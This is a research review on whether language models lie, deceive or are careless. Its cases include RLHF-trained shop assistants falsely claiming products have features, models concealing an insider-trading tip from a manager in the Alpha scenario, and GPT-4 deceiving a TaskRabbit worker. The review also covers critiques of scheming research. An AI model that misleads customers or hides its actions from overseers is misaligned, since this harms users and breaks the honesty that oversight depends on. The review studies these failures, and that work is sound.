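Another difficulty is that the measure of belief comes from asking the same model a question. In the shop, the model had to answer "yes" or "no", even where the list left the matter open and neither answer was right. RLHF may also have changed how the model answers this question. If training made it lean toward "yes" there too, belief and claim would shift in the same direction, and the index would miss some of the misreporting. If training made the belief answers more erratic, the index would rise even if the model's claims depended on its evidence as much as before. For example, if random error makes up half of the variation in measured belief, a true correlation of 0.7 shrinks to about 0.5.

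Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. Their comparison of the model's claims with the product list avoids this problem, because the researchers know what the list contains. But the comparison can't show whether the model processed the list correctly, so it would also be useful to probe the model's activations before and after RLHF.

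### Which reward did this?

The feedback in this experiment came from a language model rather than people. The two trained models come from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same team, which used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the customer. The larger model compared pairs of conversations and chose the service it preferred, and the researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training on each task. It made each choice before finding out whether the product met the customer's needs, so a false "yes" could earn as much approval as a true one.

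The researchers also trained models with a slightly changed procedure, in which the simulated customer gave its preference only after learning how the purchase turned out. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the options had it. The model trained on immediate approval claimed that two of them did, while the model trained with hindsight truthfully said that none did.

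A study with 200 people then compared two versions of Llama-3-8b, one trained for approval and the other on hindsight feedback. Before participants learned whether their purchase met the requirement, they rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the approval-trained version and 3.69 for the hindsight-trained one. Afterwards, the approval-trained version's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's was almost unchanged at 3.71. With the approval-trained version, 64% of participants regretted their decision, compared with 23% with the hindsight-trained one.

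Both methods reward the model for pleasing someone, but they differ in whether that person's approval depends on the truth. The harm therefore seems to come from asking for approval too early rather than from reinforcement learning as such. The harm also seems fairly specific to the task. On TrustLLM, a set of general reliability tests, approval training in the shop lowered Llama-3-8b's average score for avoiding hallucination only from 0.44 to 0.43, while hindsight training raised it to 0.50. We would expect a larger drop if approval training had made the model indifferent to truth in general.

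Liang and colleagues did find some increase in misleading language outside the shop. RLHF raised the rates of four kinds of misleading language by 27 to 58 percentage points in the shop, and by 8 to 10 points on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant. These labels are less secure than the claims about product features, because human raters hardly agreed about which replies were misleading. One of the four kinds, paltering, uses literally true statements to mislead. It became the most harmful to customers' decisions after RLHF, but it is an odd example of indifference, since choosing which truths to leave out usually requires attention to the facts.

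### When approval training changes a claim

A mathematical analysis helps to explain why the lean was so large. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study an idealised form of RLHF that maximises reward while limiting how far the model moves from its original behaviour. The trained model's probability of giving a reply is proportional to its original probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is now the reward for that reply and $\beta$ is how strongly training pushes toward reward. For any prompt, it follows that

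$$\text{odds of agreeing after} = \text{odds of agreeing before} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the original model's agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the average over its other replies. Agreement with a user's false belief increases only if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When training pushes weakly, this simply means that agreement earns a higher reward on average than correction does. When it pushes hard, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can be enough.

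A reward bonus for agreeing therefore acts much like a shift in the criterion. It multiplies the odds of a "yes" whether or not "yes" is true, and needn't affect the model's information about the truth. In the shop, RLHF multiplied Llama-3-8b's overall odds of a positive claim by about 6 when the feature was present, 21 when the list didn't show whether it was present, and 16 when it was absent. A fixed bonus would have given the same factor on every prompt, so it isn't the whole explanation, but all three factors are well above 1.

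The formula also suggests that the same reward would do less harm to a model that was already more certain. Multiplying the odds of a false claim by 16 raises its frequency from 11.8% to about 68%, but a claim made once in 1,000 replies rises to only 1.6%. Shapira and colleagues likewise say that the effect nearly disappears where the original model is confident regardless of what the user thinks. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep agreement with false beliefs from rising above its original level.

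This affects how far the shop results extend to current models. Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b are small models from 2023 and 2024 that made many mistakes about the product list even before RLHF. A leading model of late 2026 would probably make far fewer mistakes before RLHF, which should protect it, although its developers may also train it harder for reward. No one seems to have published a replication on newer models, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is unknown. The high MASK scores of some recent models show at least that extensive training doesn't have to make a model contradict its neutral answers.

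### Is "bullshit" the right word?

Philosophers applied Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to language models before anyone tried to measure it in them. In 2024, Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater distinguished hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They argued that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because a program without mental states has no concern for truth.

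No experiment could count against that argument. If lacking mental states is enough for indifference, a mindless model would produce soft bullshit even if its every claim followed accurate internal evidence. Liang and colleagues mean something different by indifference. They treat a model as having an effective belief (how it represents the world internally) and an effective intent (the outcomes it favours). They can then measure whether the model's claims depend on its beliefs, and the result can change with training.

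Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, raises a different problem for the soft version. The wind has no attitude to the truth either, but it doesn't bullshit, because it isn't saying anything. If language models have no intentions, perhaps they aren't saying anything either. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning mental states, as answering a request for facts with a claim that the model hasn't assessed for truth or falsity.

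On this definition, models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992. When she gave it the same prompt in November, it replied that there was no record of it. Fisher accepts that the change may not have lasted, since other users still got false stories. She argues that a model could check its claims against outside sources before releasing them, and would then no longer be bullshitting, even if the sources were poor and the claims false. She adds that a model that checked its claims and released only the false ones would be closer to lying.

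Fisher's definition depends on what counts as an assessment. She assumes that predicting the next word doesn't include one. The steering experiments described earlier make this less certain, because changing a direction associated with judging an answer correct also changed the model's verdict. Some assessment may therefore take place inside a model that consults no outside source. The trained shop assistant is a mixed case. It claimed the feature was present in 97.8% of the cases where it was and 67.9% of the cases where it wasn't, so the facts still affected its claims, though much less than they should have.

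The charge of bullshit also fits some kinds of output better than others. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that the charge goes naturally with the view that chatbots can't make genuine assertions. But we don't expect an apology to track the truth as an assertion should, so the fault in an insincere apology isn't indifference to truth. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge objects to blanket moral judgements of this kind and asks for memorable concepts that pick out specific faults.

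The structural indifference DeVilling describes is a property of the training objective, not the model. He writes that truth "carries no gradient", meaning that the objective doesn't push the model toward a true answer over an equally pleasing false one. This describes the first version of the shop quite well, since the customer couldn't check the claim before giving feedback. It doesn't describe RLHF in general, because raters sometimes know the answer or can look it up. DeVilling's own remedy, training raters to penalise unjustified claims and reward appropriate uncertainty, relies on this.

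Even in the shop, where his description fits, training mostly made the models say "yes" on weaker evidence, and their claims still depended on the product list. With more training of the same kind, the false-alarm rate might have kept rising until the claims no longer depended on the list. Nobody has reported how the criterion and sensitivity change during training, although researchers could calculate both from saved checkpoints.

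## When does a gap between evidence and report amount to deception or carelessness?

The shop assistant's claims departed from the product list in front of it, and it is tempting to call any such gap deception. The argument has three steps:

1. The model's internal evidence tracks the truth.
2. Its report departs from that evidence.
3. Therefore the model is deceiving the user.

Probes and neutral questions can support the first two steps, but the third doesn't follow from them. At least five other explanations fit both premises:

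- The evidence never reaches the process that writes the report, much as blindsight patients respond accurately to things they say they can't see.
- The evidence reaches the report in a distorted form, as when a model's stated confidence is far too high.
- Training has made the model lean toward one response.
- The model is playing a role, and the falsehood belongs to the character.
- The model could have checked its answer but didn't.

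*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of a system that tosses two coins. The first decides whether it prints that it will or will not trade on insider information, and the second decides whether it prints that it will or will not admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system announces that it will trade and conceal the trade. This output looks deceitful even though the user's beliefs have no influence on either coin.

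A language model can also give a false answer by chance, because the software usually draws each token at random. Shkolnikov showed two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it recorded more than five. Across many such questions, the sampling rules left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases about one sampled answer in five was false, sometimes even though the model gave the true answer a higher probability. Reading the probabilities directly, or asking the same question many times, rules out chance as the explanation.

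Asking a model afterwards what it had in mind is less helpful. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model's state was too, and no run could have had its own secret choice. When later asked which option they had chosen, the models still named one, with answers spread across all ten. When the conversation did contain an established secret choice, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability. A model that later confesses to a lie may therefore be producing the confession in response to the question rather than remembering what it was doing.

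### What lying, deceiving and carelessness require

The traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to intend the listener to believe the falsehood, but some philosophers drop this condition. A guilty witness facing overwhelming evidence may say "I did not do it" without expecting anyone to believe him. He is still lying under several definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because he asserts what he believes to be false. Roy Sorensen defines lying as asserting what one doesn't believe.

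A person can deceive without making a statement, for example by packing a bag so that a thief thinks they are leaving on holiday. But it counts as deception only if the thief is misled. Many philosophers also require an intention to mislead. If Steffi wrongly believes there is no talk on Friday and tells Paul so, she has misled him, but on these accounts she hasn't deceived him.

It is less clear whether the deceiver must believe the claim is false. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Thomas Carson's definition counts this as deception, because Michael deliberately gave her a false belief that he didn't share. A speaker who is indifferent to the truth can therefore deceive people without lying in the traditional sense.

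| | What the speaker thinks of the claim | Must the speaker intend the listener to believe it? | Must the listener end up misled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying, traditional | Believes it is false | Yes | No |
| Lying, Sorensen | Doesn't believe it | No | No |
| Deceiving, traditional | Knows or believes it is false | Yes | Yes |
| Deceiving, Carson | Doesn't believe it is true | Yes | Yes |
| Carelessness | May well believe it | No | No |

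*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that people can say false things in jokes, metaphors, fiction and role-play without lying. Jennifer Saul's definition of lying excludes such cases by requiring speakers to think that they are vouching for the truth of what they say. A model that speaks for an invented company in a test may only be writing dialogue. Role-play is a much weaker excuse when the same words appear on a real company's website, because customers will rely on them.

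To be careless, a speaker must have had a way to check the claim and fallen below a reasonable standard of care by not using it. The speaker need not believe the claim is false or intend to mislead. A language model might check by rereading the prompt, searching the web, reasoning for longer, or answering several times and comparing the results. If it remains unsure, it can express that uncertainty in its answer.

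A reasonable standard has to weigh the cost of checking against the harm that it would prevent. If a check costs $k$, has probability $q$ of preventing an error, and the error would do harm $L$, the check is worth making when

$$k < qL$$

An unchecked answer might be acceptable in a pub quiz but careless in advice about a drug dose. A model with no search tool and no permission to say "I don't know" may have no way to be careful, in which case the people who deployed it that way were careless.

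### Definitions that avoid intention

It is hard to establish what a model intends, so some researchers define deception by its effects. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) requires that the output communicate the opposite of a truth available to the model from its training data or the prompt, and that it serve the model's instructions if a trusting, rational recipient acts on it.

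These definitions help identify dangerous systems, since a false belief can do the same damage whatever produced it, but they are less useful for deciding what to repair. A shop's scale that always reads slightly heavy causes false beliefs that benefit the shop, but it has no motive to remove and only needs recalibrating. An overconfident chatbot that wins customers by sounding sure could meet the first definition in the same way. The word "available" is a problem in the second definition because models often can't recall facts they have stored, as Calderon and colleagues found. A truth can therefore be in the training data without affecting anything the model computes when it answers.

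*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) keeps both intention and belief in its definition of deception, which requires a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Both are difficult to measure. As Shkolnikov describes the experiments, models had to work out whether one entity could contact another under stated rules. The researchers treated an imbalance in errors between complete and broken chains of contacts as a sign of hidden intention, and a different answer to a later, simpler question as a sign of what the model had really believed.

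Shkolnikov objects that lopsided errors may only reflect lopsided ability, and that nobody showed what the model gained from misleading the user. An easier question can also help a model find an answer it didn't have before. This objection applies to some extent whenever researchers use a second question to estimate a belief, but it is weaker when the second question is as hard as the first and differs only in the pressure on the model.

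### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations differ in what should happen when researchers change the situation. The table gives the main predictions.

| Explanation | Under neutral questioning | When told to check, or when errors cost more | When the falsehood no longer serves a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Still wrong | Little change without an outside source | No change |
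| No access, or a faulty readout | Same gap, unless a different kind of question reaches the evidence | Little change | No change |
| Trained lean | Same lean | May shrink | Same lean |
| Role-play | Right outside the role | Depends on the character | Continues if it suits the character |
| Carelessness | Often still wrong | Errors shrink | No change |
| Deception | Right | May continue | Falsehood disappears |

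These are tendencies, and a capable deceiver could break them. A model that suspected a test might give the same false answer to the neutral question and so look ignorant. More than one explanation can also apply, since a model might lean toward "yes" because of training and also fail to check.

If a model is being deceptive, its false claims should also depend on the truth. Testing this requires a goal for which the most useful claim changes with the facts. A salesman who wants a customer to believe that a car has never crashed will say so whether or not it has, so his words don't reveal whether he knows. But suppose a model wins a game if its opponent looks for a ball in the wrong one of two boxes. When the ball is in the left box, the model has to point the opponent to the right box, and when researchers move the ball, it has to reverse its claim. A model trained to favor one box would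 keep naming it, and a model that didn't know where the ball was could mislead its opponent only half the time.

Researchers could also steer the activations that represent the ball's position without changing the game itself. If the model then reversed its false claim, it would be using its own representation of the truth to choose the falsehood. That would be much stronger evidence of deception than a mismatch between a probe's output and the model's answer.

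### Does the listener's knowledge matter?

Deceiving someone is pointless if they already know the truth, so Shkolnikov varied what the recipient knew when testing Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The test used a well-known scenario in which an automated trader called Alpha receives a secret tip about a merger, trades on it and reports to a manager called Amy. The model had to say whether Alpha had received non-public information before the announcement. Amy knew only what was in the report in one version, but had already learned of the tip in the other.

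When Amy didn't know, the preference for concealing the tip was on average 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen, even though neither answer earned or lost any money. Neither ignorance nor a fixed preference for one answer would predict this difference. However, its size depended heavily on wording. With positively framed questions, the difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but with negatively framed ones it was only 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

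A simpler possible explanation is that repetition alone made the true answer more likely. The sentence about Amy's knowledge told the model that she knew "the merger was communicated to you before it was public", which repeats the fact that the model had to report. Telling the model that someone other than Amy knew about the tip would test this, because it would repeat the fact without changing what Amy could learn from the report. Shkolnikov's follow-up on the wording of the recipient's belief was inconclusive.

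Changing the payoff gave weaker support for deception. Giving Alpha the objective of maximising returns increased Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen the increases were 9 and 4 points. If the models were pursuing the stated objective, concealment should have fallen when it forfeited the gains. The pattern looks more like playing a ruthless trader, with some sensitivity to the payoff. But Shkolnikov's checks on whether the models had represented the payoff properly fell below standard in these conditions, so the comparison is only exploratory.

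The models also concealed much less when they had to find the method themselves. When they already had an objective and a reason to conceal, also telling them to describe the trade as the result of public analysis raised concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The increases were 36 and 29 points when the models could reason first and Shkolnikov measured their preference before they committed to an answer.

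Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows a deceptive goal originating in the model, because the prompt or the training data could have supplied it. That seems right, but it matters more for questions about agency than about deception. A con artist who learned every trick from someone else is still deceiving people, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system.

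### Raising the cost of a mistake

A careful speaker takes more care when a mistake would cost more. Two experiments that raised the stakes seem to give opposite results.

Servajean and Servajean then gave GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral the same three tasks as in the confidence tests described earlier, but warned them that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk. The models became more reluctant to give that answer. GPT-5's decision criterion was more than 0.6 standard deviations to the cautious side in every task, whichever answer carried the risk. Across the three models, 25 of the 27 comparisons between risk conditions showed a significant shift in the expected direction, although a few of the shifts may have been too small to matter.

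A model could produce such a shift without consulting its evidence, by switching some of its risky answers at random, but this would also lower d′. Suppose the risky answer is "yes" and a model has a d′ of 2 and no lean. To move its criterion to 0.6 by random switching, it would have to change about 37% of its "yes" answers to "no", which would lower its d′ to about 1.4. Servajean and Servajean found no clear practical difference in d′ in 23 of the 27 comparisons, so the models mostly seem to have switched the answers for which their evidence was weakest. The exceptions include GPT-5 on the missing-"the" task, where d′ differed by up to 41% between conditions.

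For the model in this example, properly shifting the criterion to 0.6 would cut the more serious error from 16% to 5% of cases but raise the other error from 16% to 34%. That is sensible if the first error is much worse, but it differs from checking more thoroughly. A person who looked at the evidence again would reduce both errors, which would show up as a higher d′.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the cost of every wrong answer and let models avoid it by abstaining. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points and "ABSTAIN" earned nothing. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is

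$$p - (1-p)\lambda$$

which is positive only when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 10, the model should answer only if it is more than 91% sure, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is more than 99% sure.

The ten models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Their stated confidence hardly changed as the penalties rose, which isn't a fault, because the chance that Canberra is Australia's capital doesn't depend on the penalty for getting it wrong. But the models failed to act on the confidence they stated. On graduate-level science questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano's average stated confidence was 68%, and its decision to answer or abstain agreed with its stated confidence on only 0.5% of questions. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference for any of them.

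Other models failed for a different reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3-Next-Thinking's average stated confidence was 94%, with a calibration error of 0.82. Overconfidence explains much of its failure, since a model that is really 94% sure should answer when the penalty is 10. Both versions of the prompt also asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged it to answer.

In the design with a single risky answer, a model only had to favour the safer one, but when all errors carried a numerical penalty, it had to work out a threshold, compare its confidence with it and decline to answer if its confidence was too low. A model might manage the first task and fail the second because it can't carry out these steps or because the prompt favours answering, and neither would be carelessness in the ordinary sense.

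### Abstaining without following the rule

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated some of these steps in 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told each model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a stated threshold. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate slightly, by 0.8 points. Without it, the rate fell by 5.5 points.

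So a model can abstain constantly without weighing the stakes. Moon then removed the need to estimate confidence by telling the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right and asking whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means switching between answering and abstaining exactly at the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, they scored 0.037. Carelessness therefore can't fully explain their failure to abstain at the right times, because they mostly didn't apply the rule even when given the probability. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on a smaller version of this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. Yet when they had to answer questions themselves, raising the threshold changed how often they abstained by only about three points.

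The small models had useful information about their own errors. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the probability of "yes" into a realistic chance of being right, and then applied the 50% threshold instead of leaving that to the model. This would have let the models answer 46% of questions with 71% accuracy, compared with only about 7% of questions answered under the "I abstain" line. The conversion relied on known answers to other questions in the same test, and it worked less well when Moon fitted it on one set of questions and applied it to another.

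Training didn't reliably fix the problem. Moon trained one 7-billion-parameter model to abstain according to the threshold, and it answered only 1% of questions when the threshold was 75%. But the model had learned to abstain in response to a particular form of prompt, and when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered at least 93%.

Results with other models are more encouraging. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gave models four-choice questions with an explicit fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its rescaled log-probability confidence was 77%. In Gemma 3 27B, steering activations from low to high confidence cut abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%. This is good evidence that something inside the model controls whether it abstains, but it may not be confidence alone.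 The researchers built the steering direction from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the direction already partly encoded abstention.

The prompt's wording mattered there too. Gemma almost never abstained under the first prompt that stated a threshold, unless the threshold was very high. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of that prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain most often at a threshold of 100%.

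Asking a model to take more care gives more direct evidence of something like carelessness. Simhi and colleagues tried this with an instruction to be entirely factual, which helped almost only where the model had shown it could answer. Whether a model is careless for not taking that care unprompted depends on how much effort it requires. A moment of attention to the prompt is reasonable to expect, but several minutes of reasoning about every trivia question would be excessive.

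### Lessons from talking to apes

Some researchers think that studies of AI deception have been too quick to infer motives from striking behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares work on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

In early research, a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange, with no grammatical structure. The earlier researchers had collected impressive anecdotes without asking how often the animals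 would have produced such combinations by chance.

*Lessons from a Chimp* criticizes research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking proper controls, having no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describing its results in terms of beliefs and desires that the experiments don't establish. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be blind and persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Accounts often omit that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

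The critics' complaint about controls is the most relevant here. In many experiments, a model receives two conflicting goals and sometimes follows the one that sounds sinister. The critics suggest repeating such experiments with an innocuous story, such as one where the model is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If it wavers between desserts as often as between obeying a shutdown command and finishing its task, the wavering is probably a general response to conflicting instructions. The critics also say that a model deceives only if it misleads someone while privately representing the truth accurately, and that researchers should be cautious about using the word "deception" where they can't show both.

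The critics anticipate the reply that models sometimes write in their reasoning that they intend to mislead. They accept this as suggestive, but point out that written reasoning may only partly reflect how a model reaches its answer. They also anticipate the reply that the ability to deceive is dangerous even without a tendency to do so. They answer that the danger is of a different order if a model deceives only on instruction, because its users can tell it not to.

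A third reply, drawn from signal detection, is that we should adopt a liberal criterion and treat any sign of scheming as evidence, because scheming could be catastrophic. The critics object that the importance of an outcome shouldn't affect how we assess the evidence for it. But a possible catastrophe can justify acting on weaker evidence, just as a doctor may order a scan for a patient who probably doesn't have cancer. A developer could restrict a model after an ambiguous result while still describing the result as ambiguous.

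Some experiments avoid part of the critique. The MASK benchmark compares the answers models give under pressure with their answers to neutral prompts across many examples, and Hollinsworth and colleagues collected true and false answers to exactly the same prompt. These designs address the objections that the evidence is anecdotal and that the model simply didn't know the answer. They provide weaker evidence about motive, because few of them remove or reverse the goal the falsehood supposedly serves.

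The critics also compare a model to an actor. We learn little about how actors behave at home from their willingness to play gangsters on stage. This is a good reason not to infer a model's lasting character from one scenario. The comparison is less reassuring when the model can send emails or place trades, because an action taken in character has the same consequences as any other.

### Do models treat unspoken knowledge as dishonesty?

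If a model treated reporting against its own evidence as lying, training it to do so in one area might make it more dishonest in others. Researchers tested this in July 2026 with Qwen 2.5 32B. They had the model read 400 blog posts, reason about each author's gender and give a final answer, which was wrong 29% of the time. They then trained some copies of the model on its right answers and others on its wrong ones. In a second version, they took the 284 right answers and, for some copies, reversed only the final word, so that the reasoning supported one gender and the answer named the other.

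On 90 questions about subjects censored in China, training reduced the model's use of the government's framing by about 14 percentage points, whether the training answers were true or false. The same thing happened with Gemma 3 27B.

A harder version used persuasive arguments for the wrong gender. Across 34 such answers, a probe read the right gender from the model's activations 74% of the time. Training on these arguments slightly increased the use of government framing but didn't change behaviour on MASK. Telling the model to play a deceiver while it wrote the false arguments had no consistent effect either.

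This supports the view that a model's answer can differ from its internal evidence without the model representing anything as dishonest. But the evidence for a gap was fairly weak. The researchers trained the probe on the writers' real genders, so it may have learned to interpret clues in the posts that the model had never combined into a judgement. Writing style is also an unreliable guide to gender, so many of the wrong answers were probably honest errors.

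In work on emergent misalignment, other researchers found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior much more widely, so the null result may be specific to this task. A better test would use facts that the model reliably states when asked neutrally, and falsehoods that help it achieve something at the user's expense. The control group would learn the same falsehoods from a version of the model that had never known the facts.
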